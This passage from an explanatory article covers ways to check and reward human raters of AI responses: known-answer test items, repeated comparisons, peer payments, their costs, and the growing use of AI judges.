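Some evidence suggests that label quality has a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model separately on NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets. On a standard test, the model chose the better response 88.8% of the time after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. HelpSteer2's data also came from better and more varied models, so not all of the improvement is due to the extra raters and checks.

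### Bonuses for known answers

A requester can check raters without using peers by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who chooses how much effort to make and earns a bonus for passing a test on such items. They conclude that the items should have clear answers and look like all the others. They find such items by picking the comparisons an existing reward model is most certain about. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the recorded label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about.

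They then paid 90 people on the platform Prolific to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw test items that looked like the rest, while the other half saw the same items with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Test items | Accuracy on other items, passed | Accuracy on other items, failed |
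|---|---|---|
| Look like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated careful from careless raters somewhat better. But everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made people more careful. The seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers. In a real job, a rater could take care over obvious cases and guess on close ones without failing the test. A requester that chooses test items with an old reward model also rewards raters for agreeing with that model, including where the model is confidently wrong.

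### Bonuses for consistency

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose showing each rater some comparisons twice and paying for consistent answers. In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The two answers agree with probability (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds.

Repeated items have the greatest advantage over expert checks when opinions are divided. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the first of two responses. A fully careful rater then agrees with an expert only 58% of the time, and a rater who is careful on four comparisons in five agrees 56.4% of the time. With δ at 0.1, agreement on repeated items is 95% for the first rater and 86% for the second. Telling the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 10,000 expert checks but only about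 110 repeats. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater.

They also compare ways of paying raters. With a single bonus for passing, raters reduce their effort until they are doing just enough to pass. Paying in proportion to the share of consistent answers works better as the requester adds checks. Because the requester can't see effort directly, they lose some value under either scheme. Going from 100 to 400 repeats would cut that loss to a quarter of its original size with proportional payments, but only to about 44% with a single bonus. These results come from theory and simulation and weren't tested on human raters.

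The main weakness is the assumption that careless raters answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent and would earn the full bonus. So would someone who repeats their earlier answers from memory or copies a model that gives the same answer each time. Peer payments also reward picking the longer response, but only if the peers do the same.

### The cost of each check

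Ghafouri and colleagues describe an example job in which five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, for a total of $5,000. The table compares the extra cost of several checks on this job, assuming each expert rating costs $5.

| Check | Extra ratings | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater repeats 5% of items | 500 | $250 |
| Known-answer items make up an extra 5% | 500 | $250, plus the cost of settling the answers |
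| Second rater for 5% of items | 500 | $250 |
| Expert rates 5% of items | 500 | $2,500 |
| Second rater for every item | 10,000 | $5,000 |

Peer payments can give raters a reason to be careful without the expense of rating every item twice, as long as raters can't tell which items are shared. Two raters are paid for each shared item, so 500 shared items give each rater about 200 payments. With that many payments, an honest rater in the earlier example with neighbourhood bins one point wide would earn more than a careless one about 98% of the time. If only a tenth of the items are shared, each payment must be ten times as large to give raters the same incentive on every item.

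This works less well when many raters each do a small share of the job. With 130 items per rater, a 5% overlap yields only about 13 payments each, and the honest rater earns more just 71% of the time. Repeated items have a similar problem, since Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater, which would be 12% to 15% of such a job.

A requester that already wants several ratings per item, as NVIDIA did, pays nothing extra for overlap. It might save money if better incentives led to fewer discarded ratings. When half of all ratings are discarded, each usable one costs twice the listed price. Raising the usable share to 60% would cut that cost by a sixth, before any bonuses.

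### Scores, comparisons and AI raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues say current quality control relies on an honour code or cumbersome checks by experts. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls expert checks the industry's workhorse. It lists payment schemes based on comparing raters with each other, such as Miller et al.'s, among the methods researchers have studied.

Scores are also less common than pairwise comparisons, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call the dominant format. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replacing scores with comparisons as the central step in learning from human feedback, because comparing two responses is often easier and more reliable than scoring one. Wang and colleagues defend scores, arguing that they carry more information. For example, a model trained on separate scores for helpfulness and verbosity is less likely to treat length as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues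 gave their raters detailed scoring guidelines, whereas PRISM deliberately gave none.

AI systems now also do some of the rating. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for several widely used datasets, although many model providers' terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models. Ghafouri and colleagues write that AI judges are increasingly replacing human evaluators, but human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.
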